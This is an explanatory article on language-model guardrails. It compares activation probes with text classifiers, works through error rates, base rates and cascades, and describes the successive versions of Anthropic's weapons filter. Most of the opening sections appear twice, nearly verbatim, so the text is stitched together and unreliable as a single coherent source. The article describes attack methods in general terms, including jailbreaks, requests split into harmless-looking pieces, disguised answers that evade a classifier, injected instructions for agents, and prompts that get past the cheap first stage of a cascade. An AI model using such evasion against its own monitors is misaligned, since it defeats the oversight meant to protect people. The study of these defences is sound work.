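# Guardrails for language models that use knowledge of the model's internals, compared with testing behaviour alone

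## Guardrails, behavioural tests and what can be read inside a model

A guardrail is a check or constraint around or inside a language model, meant to prevent harmful answers or actions while the model is in use. Language models are programs that continue text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and companies rarely release one without guardrails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual kinds: banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges whether an answer is acceptable and, for models that can run code or call other software, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for filters on a model's inputs or outputs. This definition excludes steering, which changes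 a model's internal computation while it runs and does not filter text.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of guardrails for Google's Gemini models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they think current training methods are not robust enough to rely on alone. They therefore add a layer they call monitoring, which consists of systems that run alongside a deployed model and try to detect harmful requests.

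### What a guardrail reads, and how people judge it

Most guardrails read text. A text classifier, for example, is a separate model that receives only the words of a prompt or an answer and labels them harmful or harmless. Some newer guardrails instead read activations, the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it processes those words. People often confuse how a guardrail runs with how its makers concluded that it works. Makers usually rely on behaviour-only testing, in which they put examples in, look at what comes out (including any reasoning that the model writes down on the way) and count the mistakes.

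A guardrail that reads a model's activations still relies on the methods of behaviour-only testing. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as "harmful request". Kramár and colleagues run prompts labelled as cyber-attack or not through the model, store the activations and fit the probe to the labels. They use a second set of labelled prompts to choose the score at which the probe should act, and measure its mistakes on a third set, deliberately unlike the other two. Every step depends on people choosing the right examples and labelling them correctly. If all the harmful examples came from one source with distinctive phrasing, the probe could learn the phrasing and still pass any test drawn from that source.

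A guardrail can therefore use internal information as one more input while people continue to test it from outside, which requires only access to the numbers inside the model. Internal information might also justify predictions about untried inputs, but that is a much stronger claim and requires some understanding of what those numbers do.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for that token, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. These vectors are called activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple way to study them, at first in networks that recognise images. They trained a small classifier on the activations of each layer, without letting it influence the network itself, and compared these classifiers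 to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once.

The arithmetic of a linear probe fits on one line:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In a toy model with only three numbers per token, if x = (1, 0.4, −0.6), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.8, the score is 2 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. A standard function then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.62. For a whole prompt, the simplest version averages the scores of all its tokens.

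Training finds w and b, usually by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the boundary between high and low scores separates the labelled classes as well as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare logistic regression with a method that needs no fitting, which sets w to the average activation of the examples that show the behaviour minus the average of those that don't.

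Probing a model's activations can work better than reading the text because processing can make information easier to use. It can't add information about the request, since the model computes its activations from the text. Alain and Bengio found that probes on image networks did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but only the picture is useful to a person who needs to recognise the lion. Similarly, a language model's activations may already represent a garbled or coded message as a request for a poison, in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The activations also give evidence of how this particular model interprets the request, which an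 outside classifier has to guess.

Probes are also cheaper to run than a second language model. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only added cost is the probe itself, while Kramár and colleagues estimate that a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of every exchange.

### Error rates, thresholds and AUROC

A probe or a text classifier produces a score, and the guardrail acts when that score meets or exceeds a threshold that somebody has to choose. The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases the guardrail flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful cases it misses.

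Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail flags no harmless requests but misses one of the two harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches both harmful requests but also flags one of the three harmless ones. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because the harmless request at 0.6 scores higher than the harmful one at 0.4.

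Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The toy example has six such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for comparing probes because different methods put their scores on different scales. That is reasonable for research, but a guardrail in use has to act at a particular threshold, and AUROC does not measure how well it will do there.

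### When harmful requests are rare

AUROC also does not depend on how common harmful requests are, and for a public service that rate matters more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and that a detector catches 95% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, the detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real.

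| False positive rate | True alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Statisticians call the last column precision. If π is the share of cases that are harmful, then

precision = π × (share caught) / [π × (share caught) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)].

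*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violent crime, rearranges the formula to find how selective a flag must be to be right at least half the time. When 1% of cases are real, the flag must be 99 times more likely to appear on a real case than on any other. When 1 in 10,000 are real, it must be 9,999 times more likely. For the detector in the table, this ratio is 95 in the first row and 1,900 at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

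The effect appears in measurements as well as in invented examples. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can redirect an agent by planting instructions in what it reads. In the eleven published evaluations that the researchers audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of the researchers' own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, using a threshold fixed on the training data, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When only the proportion of tricky harmless cases changed, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. These detectors read records of tool calls rather than activations, but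 the formula does not depend on what a detector reads.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests running checks only at high-stakes moments, since attacks are more common then. A cascade applies a similar idea to all traffic. A check that takes little compute runs on every request and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to one that takes more. In the million requests above, a first check with a 1% false-alarm rate would pass on about 10,100 cases, 95 of them harmful, which raises the harmful share from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100. A second check with the same error rates would then leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half the alarms would be real.

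That result assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second wrongly flagged all the same requests as the first, all 10,000 false alarms would remain. So a probe might be worth adding to a cascade even if it isn't the better detector, because it makes mistakes on different requests from a text classifier. *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), research on filters for Anthropic's Claude models, reports only that a probe and an external classifier err more independently than two external classifiers do.

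### What a clean test establishes

If testers send a guardrail n requests with independent outcomes, and its true failure rate is p, the chance that it fails on none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When there are no failures, the upper bound on p at the usual 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" as a caution against calling a drug safe because no patient in the trial came to harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to attempts to provoke language models into harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520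 test prompts, the upper bound on the rate is 0.57%.

A larger test with no failures in 10,000 trials still leaves room for a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the volume of use to estimate the number of incidents. By that method, a million later requests could bring up to about 300 failures on average. There may also be none, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

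The million requests must be of the same kind as the 10,000. If the testers sent only harmful prompts, the bound applies to a million harmful prompts, which would take ten billion requests to collect if 1 in 10,000 is harmful. If they sent ordinary harmless prompts and counted false alarms, the bound applies to the false positive rate. To claim a false positive rate below 0.05%, a developer needs 6,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm.

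Independent trials are hard to get because people often build test sets from a modest number of templates, and a guardrail that handles one version of a prompt will probably handle the others from the same template. Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. With families of 25 and ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 trials then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound on failures in a million later requests rises from 300 to roughly 1,000. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is a rough shortcut, but there is no doubt that the bound rises. The problem is worse when a human attacker adapts each attempt to the last, because a hundred linked attempts count as one trial.

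Even with a huge and perfectly independent test, the bound on the failure rate holds only for inputs like those tested. Without some further assumption, it puts no limit on the failure rate for other inputs, since all the failures could occur on kinds of input that the test didn't include. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of those users were not attackers, so the comparison does not show how much the collections differ from real attacks. The detectors of Abbasi and colleagues failed under distribution shift, a difference between the data a guardrail was built on and the data it receives in use. When trained on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested on another, all of them ranked cases no better than chance, with AUROCs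 between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs reached an AUROC of 0.996 when its makers trained and tested it on the second benchmark.

Clean tests are still informative. If a model would give harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of finding no harm below 5%. Kaur, who does not claim that the mathematics is new, argues that critics of safety testing tend to overlook such cases. But the number of trials must be reported with the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding convention does not even establish that the count was zero.

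Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. An algorithm can check outputs against a list of banned phrasings, but in general none can decide whether a statement is true or what a program will do when run. Reading activations does not remove this limit, because the guard would still be computing its verdict from the prompt and the output. The theorem does not set a minimum average error rate, so a guardrail can be very good without being perfect. Amer and colleagues conclude that a requirement such as "never output X" is better written as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

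### Three grades of internal knowledge

A bound established on tested inputs doesn't cover untested ones. Knowledge of a model's internals might help cover them, depending on what people know. At the least, they have found that some pattern in the activations correlates with harmful requests, and a probe can detect it. They may also be able to name a feature, which means saying what a given component of the activations represents. Or they may have confirmed a mechanism by changing that component and finding that the model's behaviour changed as they had predicted.

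Of these, correlation is the easiest to find and the easiest to mistake for something stronger. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes experiments where the activations did not contain the feature that defined a concept, only something correlated with it. The probe still beat chance, and its accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise finds that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. Carefully chosen training data can reduce this problem somewhat. When Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), they made sure that in 29% of the examples of candid answers, the user was right and the model agreed. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify those examples. But improving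 the labelled examples is also how one would fix a text classifier.

A correlation may still be enough for a guardrail. The hypothesis is that some patterns in activations track harm closely enough, and fail differently enough from text classifiers, to make a filter more accurate or let it need less compute, even if nobody knows why they work. *Activation Monitoring* supports this, reporting that simple probes rivalled strong text classifiers and were more robust to attack. A filter that relies only on a correlation should be most likely to fail on new kinds of input, after changes to the model, or when attackers find a way to make the same request without producing the pattern.

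Naming features is meant to help with those weak points. Researchers find candidate features with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features, and name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it strongly. An engineer who could see that a filter for biological weapons relied on one feature for toxins and another for the imperative mood could remove the second before users complained. The hypothesis is that guardrails built from named features generalise better, or at least fail in ways that people can foresee. I would not take the names on trust, because each is someone's summary of a sample of texts. A feature labelled "bioweapons" could respond to any mention of a virus.

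## Guardrails, behavioural tests and what can be read inside a model

A guardrail is a check or constraint, around or inside a language model, meant to prevent harmful answers or actions while the model is in use. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and companies rarely release one without some kind of guardrail. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual kinds: banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges whether an answer is acceptable and, where the model can run code or call other software, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for filters on a model's inputs or outputs. This excludes steering,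 in which engineers change a model's internal computation while it runs instead of filtering text.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) think current training methods are not robust enough on their own. Their paper on guardrails for Google's Gemini models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore describes an extra layer called monitoring, in which systems run alongside a deployed model and try to detect harmful requests.

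### What a guardrail reads, and how people judge it

Most guardrails read text. A text classifier, for instance, is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer harmful or harmless from its words alone. Some newer guardrails instead read activations, the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it processes those words. People often confuse how a guardrail runs with how its makers came to believe that it works. Makers usually rely on behaviour-only testing, in which they put examples in, look at what comes out (including any reasoning that the model writes down on the way) and count the mistakes.

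A guardrail that reads a model's activations still shares some of the limits of behaviour-only testing. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label such as "harmful request". Kramár and colleagues run prompts labelled as cyber-attacks or not through the model, store the activations and fit the probe to the labels. They use a second set of labelled prompts to choose the score at which the probe should act, and a third, deliberately unlike the other two, to measure its mistakes. Every step depends on people choosing the right examples and labelling them correctly. If all the harmful examples came from one source with distinctive phrasing, the probe could learn the phrasing and still pass any test drawn from that source.

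A guardrail can therefore use internal information as one more input while people continue to test it from outside, which requires only access to the model's internal numbers. Internal information might also justify predictions about what will happen on inputs nobody has tried, but that is a much stronger claim and requires some understanding of what the numbers do.

### Activations and the linear probe

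A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for that token, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. These vectors are called activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied activations by training a small classifier on those of each layer, without letting it influence the network itself. They first applied this method to networks that recognise images, and compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once.

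The arithmetic of a linear probe fits on one line:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In a toy model with only three numbers per token, if x = (1, 0.4, −0.6), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.8, the score is 2 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. A standard function then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.62. The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to average the scores of its tokens.

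Training means finding w and b, usually by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the boundary between high and low scores separates the labelled classes as well as it can. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare logistic regression with a method that needs no fitting. This method sets w to the average activation of the examples that show the behaviour minus the average of those that don't.

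A probe on a model's activations can work better than a classifier that reads the text, because the model's processing can make information easier to extract. It cannot add information about the request, since the model computes its activations from the text. Alain and Bengio found that probes on image networks did better in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but only the picture helps a person spot the lion. A language model's processing may likewise have already identified a garbled or coded message as a request for a poison, and represented this in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The activations also provide evidence of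 how this particular model interprets the request, which an outside classifier has to guess.

Probes are also cheap, because the model computes its activations anyway and the only added expense is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a second language model of comparable ability instead could double the cost.

### Error rates, thresholds and AUROC

A probe or a text classifier produces a score, and the guardrail acts when that score reaches a threshold that somebody has to choose. The threshold determines both the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the guardrail flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful cases that it misses.

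Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A guardrail that flags scores above 0.7 flags no harmless requests but misses one of the two harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both harmful requests but also flags one of the three harmless ones. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because the harmless request at 0.6 scores higher than the harmful one at 0.4.

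Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. In the toy example there are six such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for comparing probes because different methods put their scores on different scales. That is reasonable for research, but a guardrail in use has to act at some threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee tolerable error rates there.

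### When harmful requests are rare

AUROC also does not depend on how common harm is, which matters a great deal for a public service. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

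| False positive rate | True alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Statisticians call the last column precision. If π is the share of cases that are harmful, then

precision = π × (share caught) / [π × (share caught) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)].

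*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violence, rearranges the formula to calculate how selective a flag must be to be right at least half the time. When 1% of cases are real, the flag must be 99 times more likely to appear on a real case than on any other. When 1 in 10,000 are real, the required factor is 9,999. For the detector in the table, this factor is 95 in the first row and 1,900 at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

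The effect appears in real measurements as well as invented examples. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can redirect an agent by planting instructions in what it reads. In the eleven published evaluations that the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, using a threshold fixed on the training data, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of easy and tricky harmless cases moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117. These detectors read records of tool calls rather than activations, but the same formula applies to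 detectors that read activations.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, which can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked. A cascade has a similar effect across all traffic. A check that uses little compute screens every request and passes only suspicious or uncertain ones to a check that uses more. In the million requests above, a first check with a 1% false alarm rate would pass on about 10,100 cases, 95 of them harmful, raising the harmful share from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half the alarms would be real.

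That result assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check wrongly flagged the same requests as the first, all 10,000 false alarms would remain. So a probe that is no better at detection than a text classifier might still be useful in a cascade if the two err on different requests. *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), research on filters for Anthropic's Claude models, makes the more cautious claim that a probe and an external classifier err more independently than two external classifiers do.

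### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers send a guardrail n requests and it fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. When n is more than about 30, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient was harmed, since that result alone doesn't show that the drug is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to attempts to provoke language models into harmful answers, where no harmful answer to 520 test prompts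 puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.57%.

A larger test with no failures in 10,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the volume of use to get the number of incidents. By that method, a million later requests could produce up to about 300 failures on average. There may also be none, and the test cannot distinguish between the two cases.

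The bound applies only to a million requests of the same kind as the 10,000 tested. If the testers sent only harmful prompts, it applies to a million harmful prompts. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, collecting that many would take ten billion requests. If the testers sent harmless prompts and counted false alarms, the bound applies to the false positive rate. A test with no false alarms must include about 6,000 harmless requests to support a claim that this rate is below 0.05%.

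Test prompts are often less independent than they look, because people often build test sets from a modest number of templates, and a guardrail that handles one version of a prompt will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard statistical correction, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 trials then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound on failures in a million later requests rises from 300 to roughly 1,000. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is a rough shortcut, but the bound certainly rises. The problem is worse when a human attacker adapts each attempt to the last, because a hundred linked attempts then count as one trial.

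However large and independent the test, the bound on the failure rate holds only for inputs like those tested. Without a further assumption, it does not limit the failure rate on other inputs, because all the failures could be among kinds of input the testers left out. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries sample ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the collections differ from real attacks.

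Abbasi and colleagues give a sharper warning about distribution shift, the difference between the data used to build a guardrail and the data it meets in use. They trained detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another. All the detectors ranked cases no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the second benchmark. A language model prompted to judge each action, with no training on either benchmark, scored 0.930.

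Clean tests are still useful. If a model would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test of 299 independent prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding none. Kaur argues that critics of safety testing tend to overlook such cases. But the number of trials must be reported with the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding convention does not establish that the count was zero.

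Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to produce any text, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. An algorithm can decide this for a list of banned phrasings, but in general not for rules that depend on whether a statement is true or on what a program will do when run. The theorem also applies to guardrails that read activations, because they still compute their verdict from the prompt and the output. It does not set a minimum average error, so a guardrail can be very good without being perfect. Amer and colleagues conclude that a requirement such as "never output X", where X is a matter of meaning or effect, is better written as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

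### Three grades of internal knowledge

A bound established by testing covers only the tested inputs. Knowledge of the model's internals might help cover the rest, but how much it could help depends on what people know. At the least, they have found that some pattern in the activations correlates with harmful requests and that a probe can read it. They may be able to name a feature, which means saying what a given component of the activations represents. Or they may have confirmed a mechanism by changing that component and seeing the model's behaviour change as they had predicted.

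Correlation is the easiest of these to establish and the easiest to mistake for stronger evidence. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes experiments in which a probe beat chance even though the activations contained only a feature correlated with the concept, not the feature that defined it. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the probe was. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. Carefully chosen examples can expose some of this reliance. When Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), 29% of their examples of candid answers were cases in which the user was right and the model agreed. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify those cases. But this remedy is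 a better set of labelled examples, which one would also want for a text classifier.

A correlation may still be enough for a guardrail. The hypothesis is that some patterns in activations track harm closely enough, and make different enough errors from text classifiers, to improve a filter's accuracy or reduce the compute it needs, even if nobody knows why they work. *Activation Monitoring* supports this hypothesis with simple probes that rivalled strong text classifiers and resisted attacks better. If the patterns are only correlated with harm, the filter should be most likely to fail on new kinds of input, after changes to the model, and when attackers find a way to make the same request without producing those patterns.

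Naming features could help with those weak points. Researchers find candidate features with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, and then try to work out what each one represents. An engineer who could see that a filter for biological weapons relied on one feature for toxins and another for the imperative mood could remove the second before it affected users. On this hypothesis, guardrails built from named features should generalise better, or at least fail predictably. However, a name based on a sample of texts may be misleading. A feature labelled "bioweapons" might respond to any mention of a virus.

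To learn whether a model uses a feature they have named, researchers have to intervene on the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and testing those hypotheses by changing the parts. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews such experiments. In one, researchers trained a probe for a grammatical property such as part of speech, deleted the direction the probe used, repeated the process, and checked how much worse the model had become at predicting text. They concluded that probes do not always find features that the model uses. Another group used a different intervention and concluded that probes can find such features.

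Bajwa and Poesio tested methods for both detecting and changing behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression gave the better detector, but adding the difference of averages to the activations changed the model's behaviour more. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. One model and three behaviours are too few to generalise from with much confidence, but the results show that a direction can be good for detecting a behaviour without being the best one for changing it.

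If a model has to use a particular mechanism to produce a harmful answer, a guardrail based on that mechanism should keep working however an attacker rewords the request, whereas one based on a correlation could fail. But changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a component does not show that the model normally relies on that component, or that it cannot produce the same behaviour another way. The component may also help the model answer harmless requests, so suppressing it could make ordinary answers worse. The practical test is whether a guardrail designed with knowledge of a mechanism does better than a low-compute probe or a good text classifier on inputs that were not used to build any of them.

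## Anthropic's weapons filter before and after it used a probe

Anthropic uses a filter to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes four versions of it. The first three read only text, while the fourth also uses a probe to read Claude's activations, so comparing them gives some idea of what a probe adds to text classifiers that were already good.

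The filter is mainly a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions.

The first version, from 2025, consisted of two text classifiers, one for what the user wrote and one for what Claude answered. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules about what Claude may help with (such as college chemistry homework) and what it may not. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more compute and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

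### Three filters that read only text

Judging questions and answers separately can miss attacks in which neither looks harmful alone. Anthropic describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. In one, the attacker breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and has Claude reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets Claude to disguise its answer so that it seems harmless to a classifier that checks the answer without the question. Such attacks can make Claude less useful to the attacker. Under some jailbreaks, its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The score fell less under other jailbreaks, so attackers may well find methods that preserve more of Claude's ability.

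The second version of the filter replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads Claude's answer together with the conversation before it. In tests by human attackers, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, but the filter needed 50% more compute.

The third version was a cascade, in which a small text classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. It used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier and was about as hard to break. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade, since updating the larger classifier cut compute threefold on its own. The small classifier used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to run on every exchange.

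### Earlier work on cheap monitors

Anthropic's researchers had already looked for a first stage that needed less compute. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of detecting requests for help with biological weapons. The researchers trained probes on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and text classifiers on smaller models from the same family. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They tested the detectors on prompts disguised in ways that the training set lacked, and on 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a Claude model in earlier attacks.

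The simplest probe, which averaged the activations over a whole prompt, did worse than the smallest text classifier. A short dangerous passage makes little difference to the average of a long prompt. A second probe scored every token, kept a running average that favoured recent tokens, and took the highest value that this average reached. It performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, at almost no extra cost. (Kramár and colleagues, whose probes for Gemini face much longer inputs, cite this moving-average design as a precursor.)

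The researchers also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier, which reused the model's computation more effectively than a probe. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size and used about as much compute as running one additional layer. When compute was very tight, though, the moving-average probe was the best first stage for a cascade. Followed by a full-sized classifier, either method cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

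Cunningham and colleagues said that nobody had yet attacked these probes directly, and that their test prompts came from people trying to defeat other defences. They also pointed out that in any cascade, an attacker can avoid the stronger classifier by finding prompts that the first stage scores as safe.

### Scoring an answer while Claude writes it

The probe in the fourth version of the filter is still a weighted sum, but for each token it uses the activations of all the model's layers, joined into one long list. Versions of the probe that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

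Even a probe that reads every layer needs very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe multiplies 188,416 pairs of numbers and adds the results, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

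Training this filter is harder than training the probes in the earlier study, which judged finished prompts. Users receive Claude's answer as it is being written (streaming), so the filter has to judge the answer after each token and stop it if it turns harmful. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges and don't mark where the harm begins.

A high score on a single odd token can make the filter stop a harmless answer, so training averages the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless because it is below zero. A run of high scores would raise the average above zero. When in use, the filter replaces the window with an exponential moving average, because that requires storing only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Of the window sizes the researchers tried,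 about 16 worked best.

The other problem concerns harmless openings. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would treat the paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and would push the probe towards a score of 50% for text that is plainly fine. To avoid this, the training procedure gives each position t a weight that depends on its smoothed score z:

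weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions

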